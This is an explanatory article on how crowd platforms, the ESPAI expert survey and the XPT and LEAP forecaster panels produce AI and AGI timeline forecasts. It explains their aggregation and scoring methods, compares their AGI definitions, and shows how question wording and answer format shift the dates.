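# Comparing crowd platforms, expert surveys and superforecaster panels on AI

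## How each kind of forecast is made

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give either a date by which AI will reach a certain level of ability or a probability that a certain event will happen, such as an AI system helping to solve a famous mathematical problem by 2040. The level that draws the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most of the mental work people do, though the definition varies from one forecasting question to another. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to plan.

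Most of the numbers come from three kinds of source. A crowd platform is a website that lets anyone forecast and publishes a combined forecast or a market price. The best known are Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi. An expert survey is a questionnaire that researchers send to a defined group of specialists. The main one on AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research project AI Impacts. A forecaster panel is a recruited group that answers set questions, often made up of both specialists and people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two relevant panels, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025.

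All three methods combine many individual opinions into one published number. They do this in quite different ways, and that alone can explain some of the gap between two published dates.

### Medians and quartiles

Suppose five people forecast AGI in 2030, 2032, 2038, 2050 and 2100. The median is the middle answer, 2038, and the mean is 2050. If the last person had said 2300, the mean would rise to 2090 but the median would still be 2038. Most sources publish medians for dates because a few people who expect AGI in several centuries, or never, would have too much influence on a mean.

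Quartiles divide the ordered answers into four equal parts. Here the lower quartile is 2032 and the upper quartile is 2050, so the middle half of the answers falls between those years.

An expert's own uncertainty is different from disagreement between experts, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's middle estimate was 18%. It also asked for a 25th percentile, the value that each expert thinks the truth has only a 25% chance of falling below, and the median answer was 9%. So the typical expert was uncertain about the share, but saw a 75% chance that AI would assist at least 9% of work hours. Disagreement between experts shows up on another question from the same panel, the chance that AI solves or substantially helps to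 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. The median expert put it at 60%, but a quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

Across all the questions where Murphy and colleagues let experts express uncertainty, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. A published range that covers only one of these is therefore much narrower than the full spread of opinion.

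### Calibration and the Brier score

Two ideas matter most in judging forecasters, and the first is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

The other is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

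Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04 on that question. If she also gave 30% to an event that did not happen, she scores 0.09 on it, and her average is 0.065. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Anna and Ben each forecast the same twenty questions, of which ten turn out yes. Anna says 50% every time. Ben says 80% on ten questions, of which eight turn out yes, and 20% on the other ten, of which two do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben has the better Brier score (0.16 against Anna's 0.25) because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

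Nobody can compute either measure until the questions have answers, which may take decades for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Every source that scores its forecasters therefore uses other, mostly shorter-range questions.

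### Crowd platforms

Anyone who registers on Metaculus can forecast. Users earn points and a public track record, and can win money only as prizes in some tournaments. The site's combined forecast, called the community prediction, gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus takes each user's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest (1) to newest ($N$), and weights the forecast at rank $n$ in proportion to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$.

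This weighting strongly favors recent forecasts. On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest twelve forecasts carry about half of the total weight. A dozen active users who change their minds after a big model release can move the published figure a long way, even if most of the people who have forecast on the question don't update. The weighting keeps the figure current, but it also means that a headline count of 1,800 forecasters overstates how many people are behind today's figure.

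For a yes-or-no question, the Metaculus community prediction is the weighted median of users' probabilities. For a date question, each user enters a probability curve over possible dates, and Metaculus averages the curves using the same weights. The date people quote is the median of the averaged curve.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic scoring rule. Its baseline score for a yes-or-no question is $100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$, where $p$ is the probability the user gave to what happened. A 50% forecast scores zero. Giving 80% to the right outcome earns about 68 points, giving it 20% loses about 132, and giving it 1% loses more than 560. The Brier score penalizes a nearly certain but wrong forecast much less, because it can never exceed 1 on a question. Metaculus averages points over the time a question is open, so a good forecast scores more if it is made early. It also publishes a peer score that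 compares each user with the others on the same question. Under both the logarithmic rule and the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. On the AGI questions, though, they receive no points until the question resolves.

Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi run prediction markets. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents is usually read as a 30% chance of the event. A trader who believes the true chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents on each contract she buys at 30, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes it is 20% takes the other side, which pushes the price down. The price settles roughly where these pressures balance, which makes it an average of beliefs weighted by money, so one rich and confident trader can count for more than a hundred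 cautious ones.

Kalshi is a US-regulated exchange that checks its customers' identity, while Polymarket settles in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar and blocks users from some countries. Manifold lets almost anyone trade, but in play money, and an automatic rule moves the displayed probability after every bet. Any Manifold user can write a question, and whoever writes it normally decides how it resolves, so two Manifold markets with nearly the same title can resolve differently.

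Reading a price as a probability works best for events a few weeks or months away, because money tied up in a longer contract could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a trader is 95% sure of an event five years away and could earn 4% a year in a bank. A dollar in five years is worth about 82 cents to her today, so she will pay at most 78 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. She would bet against the event only if the price rose above about 96 cents. At any price in between, she has no reason to trade and won't correct the market. Similarly, a contract on an event traders think very unlikely can stay at 10 cents or more, because betting against it ties up 90 cents for years to win 10. Some exchanges pay interest on certain positions, which narrows the range of uncorrected prices, but the effect is still worth checking for in contracts about AGI by 2030 or later.

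### Expert surveys: ESPAI

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The only criterion for an invitation is a recent publication in a leading AI venue, and no forecasting record is required. For the 2023 survey, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR) and found e-mail addresses for 92% of them, or 20,066 people. In a small trial, it offered payment to one random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. Some 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question between 11 and 24 October 2023, a response rate of 15%.

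For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to authors who had published at the same venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, reports 19,874 addresses, 2,052 replies and a 10% response rate. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 respondents, who answered in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Its results page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, lists 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, when the survey drew on only two venues.

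With a response rate of 10% or 15%, the people who answer may hold different views from those who ignore the e-mail. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that nobody would join or stay away because of strong feelings about risk. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. The team also looked up public details of people who had not replied, and Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2023 round, that most groups responded at similar rates. These checks cover traits that can be looked up, such as seniority or country of study, but they can't show directly whether the people who did not reply hold different opinions about AGI.

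The headline sample is larger than the sample behind most individual results because AI Impacts shows each respondent a random part of the questionnaire, so that it can ask more questions in the same time. It also words some questions in several ways to see whether the wording changes the answer. In 2023 it had 1,714 answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers), only 774 on the full automation of labor (when every occupation could be fully automated), and around 250 on each of 39 narrower tasks.

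Turning the answers into a date takes three steps:

1. Half of the respondents give the number of years until they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half give the probability of the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points that pair a year with a probability.
2. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's three points, rising from zero toward certainty. It uses a gamma distribution, a standard shape for waiting times.
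3. It averages the curves, year by year, and reads off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The published "50% by 2047" from the 2023 survey is the year when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the median of their own 50% dates. If three people's curves give HLMI by 2040 probabilities of 20%, 40% and 90%, the average is 50% and the combined forecast is 2040, even though two of the three think it will more likely come later. Metaculus uses the same kind of averaging for date questions, but the survey counts every respondent equally and nobody can update an answer after it closes.

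AI Impacts does not score respondents. They get the same $50 whatever they write, with no reward for spending another hour on a hard question, and they build up no record that could later earn them a larger weight. Grace estimates that the survey takes about 15 minutes. In the FAQ, she describes the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. But she thinks they are worth having, because policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own. One can still check the group's combined forecasts against events.

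### Superforecasters and panels: XPT and LEAP

The term superforecaster comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored in the early 2010s. Volunteers gave probabilities on hundreds of questions about world politics and economics, and the organisers scored them with the Brier score. Murphy and colleagues count people as superforecasters if they finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of the tournament, or if they had a very accurate record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose operator adds its best performers to the pool. Most qualified through the tournament. Earlier research found that their advantage lasted across several years, so luck cannot explain much of it, but the questions were geopolitical and most resolved within a year or so. Superforecasters need not have any special knowledge of AI.

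Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the XPT, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They forecast long-term risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some accounts mistakenly swap the sizes of the two groups.

The tournament had four stages. In the first, everyone forecast alone. In the second, participants worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, whose members argued over their differences and revised their forecasts. In the last stage, each team read another team's written arguments and could revise again until the tournament closed on 31 October 2022. The organisers could therefore see how much people changed their forecasts after encountering the other side's arguments, which they could not measure with a survey that everyone answers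 once and alone.

The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Rewarding accuracy is straightforward on questions that resolve within a few years but impractical on a question about the year 2100, so the organisers also rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts. This gives participants a reason to understand views they reject, but it does not reward the truth directly. If everyone shares the same mistake, a participant who predicts that mistake will do well.

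The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the same panel every month for three years. The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of them keen participants in earlier studies. The institute reweights the public's answers to match the US population.

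Each monthly wave covers a theme. The first three covered the general pace of progress, AI in science, and AI's adoption in society. Panelists give written reasons for their forecasts, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as ESPAI respondents are asked to spend. For quantities such as electricity use, panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The institute publishes the median of the 50th percentiles separately for experts, superforecasters and the public. It plans to measure accuracy as the questions resolve and to ask the panel many of the same questions again later.

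Murphy and colleagues use averages instead of medians for two questions where each respondent splits 100% among several scenarios, because the medians might not add up to 100%. One of these, LEAP's best-known question, describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. On average, experts gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the question asks what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each scenario in December 2030. Someone who is quite sure that 30% of the panel will pick "rapid" should answer 30%, even if she is just as sure that most of the panel will pick something else. The commenter was not certain that this was an error, but on that wording the 23% is closer to an expected share of votes than to the probability of rapid progress.

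The table sets the sources side by side. "Scored" means that someone checks individual forecasters' answers against what happened.

| Source | Who answers | How often | Scored? | How the answers are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Anyone who registers | Continuously, while a question is open | Yes, in points, once a question resolves | Weighted median for yes-or-no questions; weighted average of curves for dates; recent forecasts count most |
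| Manifold | Anyone who registers, in play money | Continuously | Through gains and losses in play money | Market price, set by an automatic rule |
| Polymarket, Kalshi | Traders using real money, subject to each site's rules on access | Continuously | Through gains and losses in money | Market price, so larger stakes count for more |
| ESPAI | Authors at six leading AI venues (two before 2023); 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024 | 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 | No | Equal-weight average of fitted curves for dates |
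| XPT | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | Once, in four stages, June to October 2022 | Yes, on questions that have resolved; on long-range ones, for predicting other participants' forecasts | Median of each group |
| LEAP | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public at launch | Monthly since June 2025, with some questions repeated | Planned, as questions resolve | Median of each group; mean where the answers must add up to 100% |

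## Read what each AGI question asks

In autumn 2026, a reader could find four current median dates for something like human-level AI: 2028, 2032, 2042 and 2050. Each date comes from a differently worded question. The wording determines what a system must be able to do, how well and how cheaply it must do it, and who judges whether it has succeeded. Changing any of these can move the date by years.

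### Metaculus: two lists of tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI, which forecasters often call the weak and strong questions. Both define AGI as a single system that can pass four tests.

The weak question now asks about "weakly general AI". It first ran as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and a typical college-educated person should find its tests easy. The system must:

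- pass a Turing test good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, which a chatbot contest offered for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a typed conversation;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy);
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
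- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, opened the strong question under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A market that copies it, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the criteria in full. Here it is enough that at least some humans could pass. The system must:

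- pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and in which the judges have instructions to ask hard questions that would expose a computer;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions, once someone has fitted it with suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad question-and-answer test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
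- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with only one answer allowed per problem.

Under either question, a developer can't qualify by simply connecting four specialist programs. The system has to be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the objects it sees while it plays or builds.

Neither question requires a formal exam. Metaculus can resolve either one on a direct demonstration, or on a confident and credible statement by the developers that an existing system could pass. If people dispute a claim on the weak question, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. Such a committee can also resolve the strong question without a demonstration or statement, and Metaculus's administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed. Either question resolves to the day someone first described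 the system and its abilities in public, which may be long before the ruling.

These rules could make the dates earlier or later. A company that wants credit for building AGI could trigger an early resolution with a statement. But no company earns much by showing that its model can finish Montezuma's Revenge, and a model trained on a large part of the public web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. A system far beyond the intended level might therefore take years to qualify formally. Forecasters on the weak question also have to guess how long this will take, so their date partly reflects when they expect someone to run the tests.

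### ESPAI and LEAP: whole jobs

AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including plumbing and surgery as well as office work, but gives no list of tests for it. Respondents estimate when this will become feasible, even if nobody has bought such machines. In the 2023 round, Sandkühler and colleagues presented the dates as conditional on science continuing undisrupted. The definition doesn't require a single system. It also leaves open whether "human workers" means typical workers or the best ones, and nobody will ever have to decide which.

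LEAP's panel answered an AGI question in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor.

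Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this to happen if it does. They did not directly forecast when such a system would arrive. Experts gave a median probability of 80% and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

A footnote to the same article gives a different definition, the first year in which a commercial AI system outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, and the footnote has no cost limit or panel vote. The longer, 90th-percentile version is probably the one to use, because it appears beside the results and its thresholds are precise enough to put to forecasters, but it still needs checking against the questionnaire on LEAP's website. If panelists saw the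 footnote's version, they were dating a harder achievement, and 2050 is even less comparable with Metaculus's dates than it looks.

The table compares the four definitions.

| | Metaculus, weak | Metaculus, strong | LEAP, Wave 8 | ESPAI's HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | Pass four tests | Pass four harder tests | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Every task |
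| Physical work | None | Build one model car | None | All of it |
| Standard | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some people | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Better than human workers |
| Cost | No limit | No limit | At most five times human labor | Less than human labor |
| Stage | Someone describes it in public | Someone describes it in public | On sale | Feasible |
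| Who decides | Demonstration or developers' statement; author and two experts in a dispute | Demonstration, developers' statement, or vote of the author and two experts | More than half of the panel | Nobody |

### The current dates

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed medians of 23 August 2028 for the weak question and October 2032 for the strong one. Portfolio reports that ESPAI respondents' combined chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2042. It also reports the survey team's warning that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

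| Question | Who answered | When | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak | About 1,800 forecasters, with recent forecasts weighted most | 26 July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong | About 1,900 forecasters, weighted the same way | 26 July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Manifold's copy of the strong question | 23 traders in play money | April 2026 | 2036 (an average, not a median) |
| ESPAI, HLMI | Authors at six AI venues; 1,580 in the whole survey | December 2024 | 2042 |
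| LEAP, AGI | Superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP, AGI | AI experts | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Two rows share the same wording. Manifold's date for the strong milestone is about three and a half years later than Metaculus's, but Manifold displays an average, which a few very late dates can pull well past the median, so the two crowds may hardly disagree. Manifold's figure also comes from only 23 traders, so it could move a good deal if one or two changed their minds.

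The medians also make the sources look further apart than they are. In late October 2025, the strong Metaculus question had a median of June 2033, and the middle half of its probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045. LEAP's experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. Both groups think 2039 to 2045 is quite possible, even though their medians are 18 years apart.

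### Which order the dates should come in

Some of these definitions imply others. Suppose that any system that satisfies definition B must also satisfy definition A. Then A can't arrive later than B, and for every year $t$:

$$P(T_A \le t) \ge P(T_B \le t)$$

Here $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the arrival dates of A and B. Anyone with consistent beliefs must give A a median date no later than B's. A group's combined forecast must follow the same order if the same people answer both questions at the same time and their answers are combined in the same way. When published medians break this order, the cause must be a difference in the people, the forecast dates or the method of combining answers, or else inconsistent answers.

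HLMI almost implies the strong Metaculus milestone, because machines that did every task better than human workers could build the model car, answer the exam questions and write the programs. HLMI could be a collection of separate machines, while the Metaculus question requires a single system, but combining them by then would probably take little work. The strong milestone should therefore come first, and the forecasts put it first, in 2032, with HLMI in 2042.

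HLMI also comes close to implying LEAP's AGI. It covers physical work as well as everything in LEAP's definition, and it must cost less than human labor, while LEAP allows five times the cost of human labor. So LEAP's date should be earlier. But LEAP's experts said 2050 and its superforecasters 2047, while ESPAI's respondents said 2042 for HLMI, the harder achievement.

LEAP's extra conditions could explain part of the reversal, perhaps a few years of it. A feasible system may take some years to go on sale, and then more than half of a panel has to agree that it qualifies. HLMI's "better than human workers" might also mean better than ordinary workers, which is a lower standard than the 90th percentile. The survey dates don't obviously explain the reversal, since ESPAI's answers are more than a year older and researchers' medians had been moving earlier from one round to the next.

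The remaining gap is either a real difference between the two groups or a problem with the 2042 figure. ESPAI's results support the second explanation at least as much as the first, because the same survey put the automation of every occupation at 2098, more than half a century after the automation of every task. A group that answers two such similar questions so differently has not given a precise date for either.

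A system could satisfy LEAP's question without satisfying the strong Metaculus question, or the reverse. It could do the work of every lawyer and accountant but be unable to build a model car, or it could build the car, pass the Turing test and score 90% on the exams but be unable to hold down an office job. The robotics test alone should make Metaculus's date later. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, calls the Metaculus definition too strict because robotics lags behind other AI abilities. The review also calls it too loose because it doesn't test for working on long projects or having new scientific insights. On that view, a system could easily pass all four tests and still fail at most remote jobs.

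LEAP's requirement is also very broad. The system has to clear the bar in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation where it does so. Suppose a forecaster divides such work into 20 fields and gives AI a 95% chance of clearing the bar in each one by 2035. If the fields were independent, the chance of clearing all 20 would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Fields usually progress together, so the actual chance is higher than 36%, but it can't exceed 95% and is probably well below it. Metaculus's lists also require the system to meet every item, but they have only four items.

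LEAP's other answers support the idea that breadth matters. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as judged by the benchmark of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The median expert gave a 50% chance of 2030 or earlier, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups expect fast progress on a demanding benchmark but put AGI around twenty years later. Their late AGI date seems to reflect how far they think a benchmark result is from doing whole jobs across the economy, rather than a general belief that AI progress is slow.

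The questions also differ in who decides whether AGI has arrived. Metaculus accepts a credible statement by the developers, who may be the first to want to make one. LEAP requires a majority of a large, mixed panel to agree, and some panelists will be slow to accept that a system meets every part of the definition. This difference would clearly make the LEAP question resolve later, although the results don't show by how much.

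### Did the XPT superforecasters answer Metaculus's question?

All of these comparisons vary both the question and the people answering it. The effect of the people would be clearer if two groups answered the same question on the same day. The XPT seems to offer this, since 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters in the tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 "using the same definition as Metaculus".

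The tournament's definition of AGI differed from both Metaculus definitions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, reproduces the tournament's question, which combines parts of both Metaculus lists of requirements but replaces assembling a model car with playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

| | Metaculus, weak | XPT | Metaculus, strong |
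|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics | "High competency" on questions from diverse fields | 75% on every subject and 90% on average |
| Programming | None | "High competency" on interview-level APPS problems | 90% on interview-level APPS problems |
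| Remaining test | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge | Model-car assembly |
| Median on 31 October 2022 | 2028 | Superforecasters 2060, experts 2046 | 2040 |

The forecasts can still be compared, and the mismatch between the questions even makes the comparison more informative. Hadshar rates the XPT question as harder than Metaculus's weak AGI question and easier than its strong one. If Metaculus's forecasters had answered the XPT question at the end of October 2022, their median should therefore have fallen between 2028 and 2040. The XPT's superforecasters said 2060, so the different people and procedure account for a gap of 20 to 32 years. The XPT's experts said 2046, 6 to 18 years later than Metaculus.

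Two XPT teams pointed out that the milestone could come long after AI had reached the intended level, because nobody might ever build a system with exactly these four abilities, or researchers might pick a game other than Montezuma's Revenge. Metaculus's strong question doesn't have this problem. But its weak question includes the same game, and the median forecast was still 2028, so uncertainty about who will run the test can hardly explain why the XPT date is three decades later.

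None of the other differences between the XPT and Metaculus looks large enough to explain the 20-year gap. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters answered this question, and only nine of the experts who answered it were AI specialists. The XPT's teamwork and its rewards for predicting other people's forecasts may have shifted some answers. Some participants may have stopped updating well before the tournament closed, while Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts.

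The superforecasters also knew what Metaculus was predicting. One team wrote that the XPT question was easier than Metaculus's AGI question, whose median was then 2043, and that Metaculus would presumably give it an earlier date. The team still chose a later date, probably because its members thought Metaculus's forecasters underestimated how hard it is for one system to combine several abilities that AI did not yet have. Another team cited an argument that Metaculus is too optimistic about technology in general, but a member of the first team argued that Metaculus had a solid record and deserved some deference. So the gap reflects a considered disagreement about how fast AI would become general, which looked rather different after ChatGPT was released a month later.

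The superforecasters' 2060 median is safer to quote than the 25% date, which no one in the XPT gave. The XPT asked each person for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and the superforecasters' group medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120. A straight line between a 5% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060 reaches 25% in 2046, so 80,000 Hours' 25% date, which is 2048 in its text and 2047 in its table, must come from a similar interpolation.

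The same table marks a third group as using Metaculus's definition: Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with very strong records who follow AI closely. But the definition Hadshar quotes for the team requires only that a system pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. In January 2023 the team gave this a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050, which is much earlier than the XPT superforecasters' dates. Samotsvety's test doesn't include robotics, exams or a video game, and the team made its forecast after ChatGPT's release, so it is unclear whether knowledge of AI explains the gap.

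### The same people on different questions

The XPT also lets us compare forecasts from roughly the same people under different definitions of AGI. In one question, forecasters estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Interpolating linearly between the last two points, they reach 50% in about 2077, some 17 years later than their date for the four tests. The experts gave 45.5% by 2050 and 85% by 2100, so they reach 50% in about 2056, ten years after their date for the tests.

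A survey after the tournament used a definition much closer to LEAP's. It described AGI as a world in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labor, or in which AI brings about an equally profound transformation. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave this a 13% chance by 2070. They gave a 3.8% chance to a more demanding outcome by the same year, in which annual world economic output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Those who had also answered the four-test question had given that version of AGI a 50% chance by 2060.

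The survey behind these later answers offered no reward and involved no teamwork. People answered it over several months, some after ChatGPT came out, and some of the replies contradict each other. But the gap between 50% by 2060 and 13% by 2070 is too large for these weaknesses to fully explain, and the definitions would lead one to expect a gap in this direction. People who think a machine could pass a set of tests around the middle of the century can still doubt that it will replace human labor within the following decade.

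In 2022, asking different people moved the forecast date by at least 20 years, and changing the definition of AGI moved it by a similar amount or more. Either effect could explain the 18-year gap between LEAP's experts and the strong Metaculus question in 2026. The choice of forecasters may matter less now, since the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts' on the XPT's question but only three years earlier on LEAP's. That still doesn't show how LEAP's panel would answer Metaculus's question, and the simplest way to find out would be to ask the panel that question word for word.

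## Put the answers in the same form

Forecasts of nearly the same event can be decades apart because one group was asked for a year and the other for a probability, or because one question described work as tasks and the other as jobs. AI Impacts measured both effects in ESPAI by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. The groups should therefore have held similar views on average, so a large gap between their answers must come mostly from the question. Readers also have to do some arithmetic before comparing LEAP's AGI date with anyone else's, and LEAP's best-known percentage is not the probability it seems to be.

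### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI asks half of its respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. Each respondent keeps the same form throughout the survey. In 2023, about 850 people answered the HLMI question in each form.

In the journal article on that round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the half of respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years after 2023, in 2040. The half who gave probabilities put it 34 years after, in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging the curves of both halves.

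The effect also appears in the answers people typed, before any curve-fitting. The table shows the median answers to each version, taken from Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the data for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

| What respondents had to fill in | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
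| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

On HLMI, the median respondent who named years put the 50% point 20 years away. The median respondent who gave probabilities thought there was only a 30% chance by then, and reached 50% after 40 years. (The last row mixes 40 and 50 years because of a slip in an early round, which AI Impacts kept so that later rounds would match.)

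The same thing happens with a more ordinary milestone, the full automation of a retail salesperson's job. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance of this happening by 2043 was 50%. Among those who named years, only about 15% chose 2043 or later as the year the chance would reach 50%.

Grace and colleagues don't explain the effect or know which form gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally. One possible cause is that respondents who find a nearby year hard to imagine can write 0% beside it, but if they're asked to name the year of a 10% chance, they have to accept that such a year exists. The survey didn't test this.

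The choice between the two forms made a difference of 17 years, which is larger than a recent change in actual opinion. Between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier.

### Tasks or occupations

HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably carry out every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet respondents have put it more than half a century later in every round.

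| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | Answers | 50% chance of FAOL | Answers | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 259 | 2138 | 97 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 461 | 2164 | 202 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2116 | 774 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 1,580 in the whole survey | 2098 | 1,580 in the whole survey | 56 |

The dates and counts for the first three rounds come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues; their journal article gives 2136 instead of 2138 for FAOL in the 2016 round.

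Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. They do point out several differences between the questions besides the words "task" and "occupation":

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption.
- Before the FAOL question, respondents dated the automation of four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they expected to be among the last to go.
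- Some people may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks.
- Some may have dated the actual replacement of workers, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap. Adamczewski gets a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051 with the survey's original method. If respondents regarded HLMI and FAOL as the same event, only the risk of disruption would separate their answers. They gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, so to give FAOL less than 20% by then, they would have to think there was more than a 60% chance of a disaster stopping AI progress before 2047. It is hard to believe many AI researchers think this.

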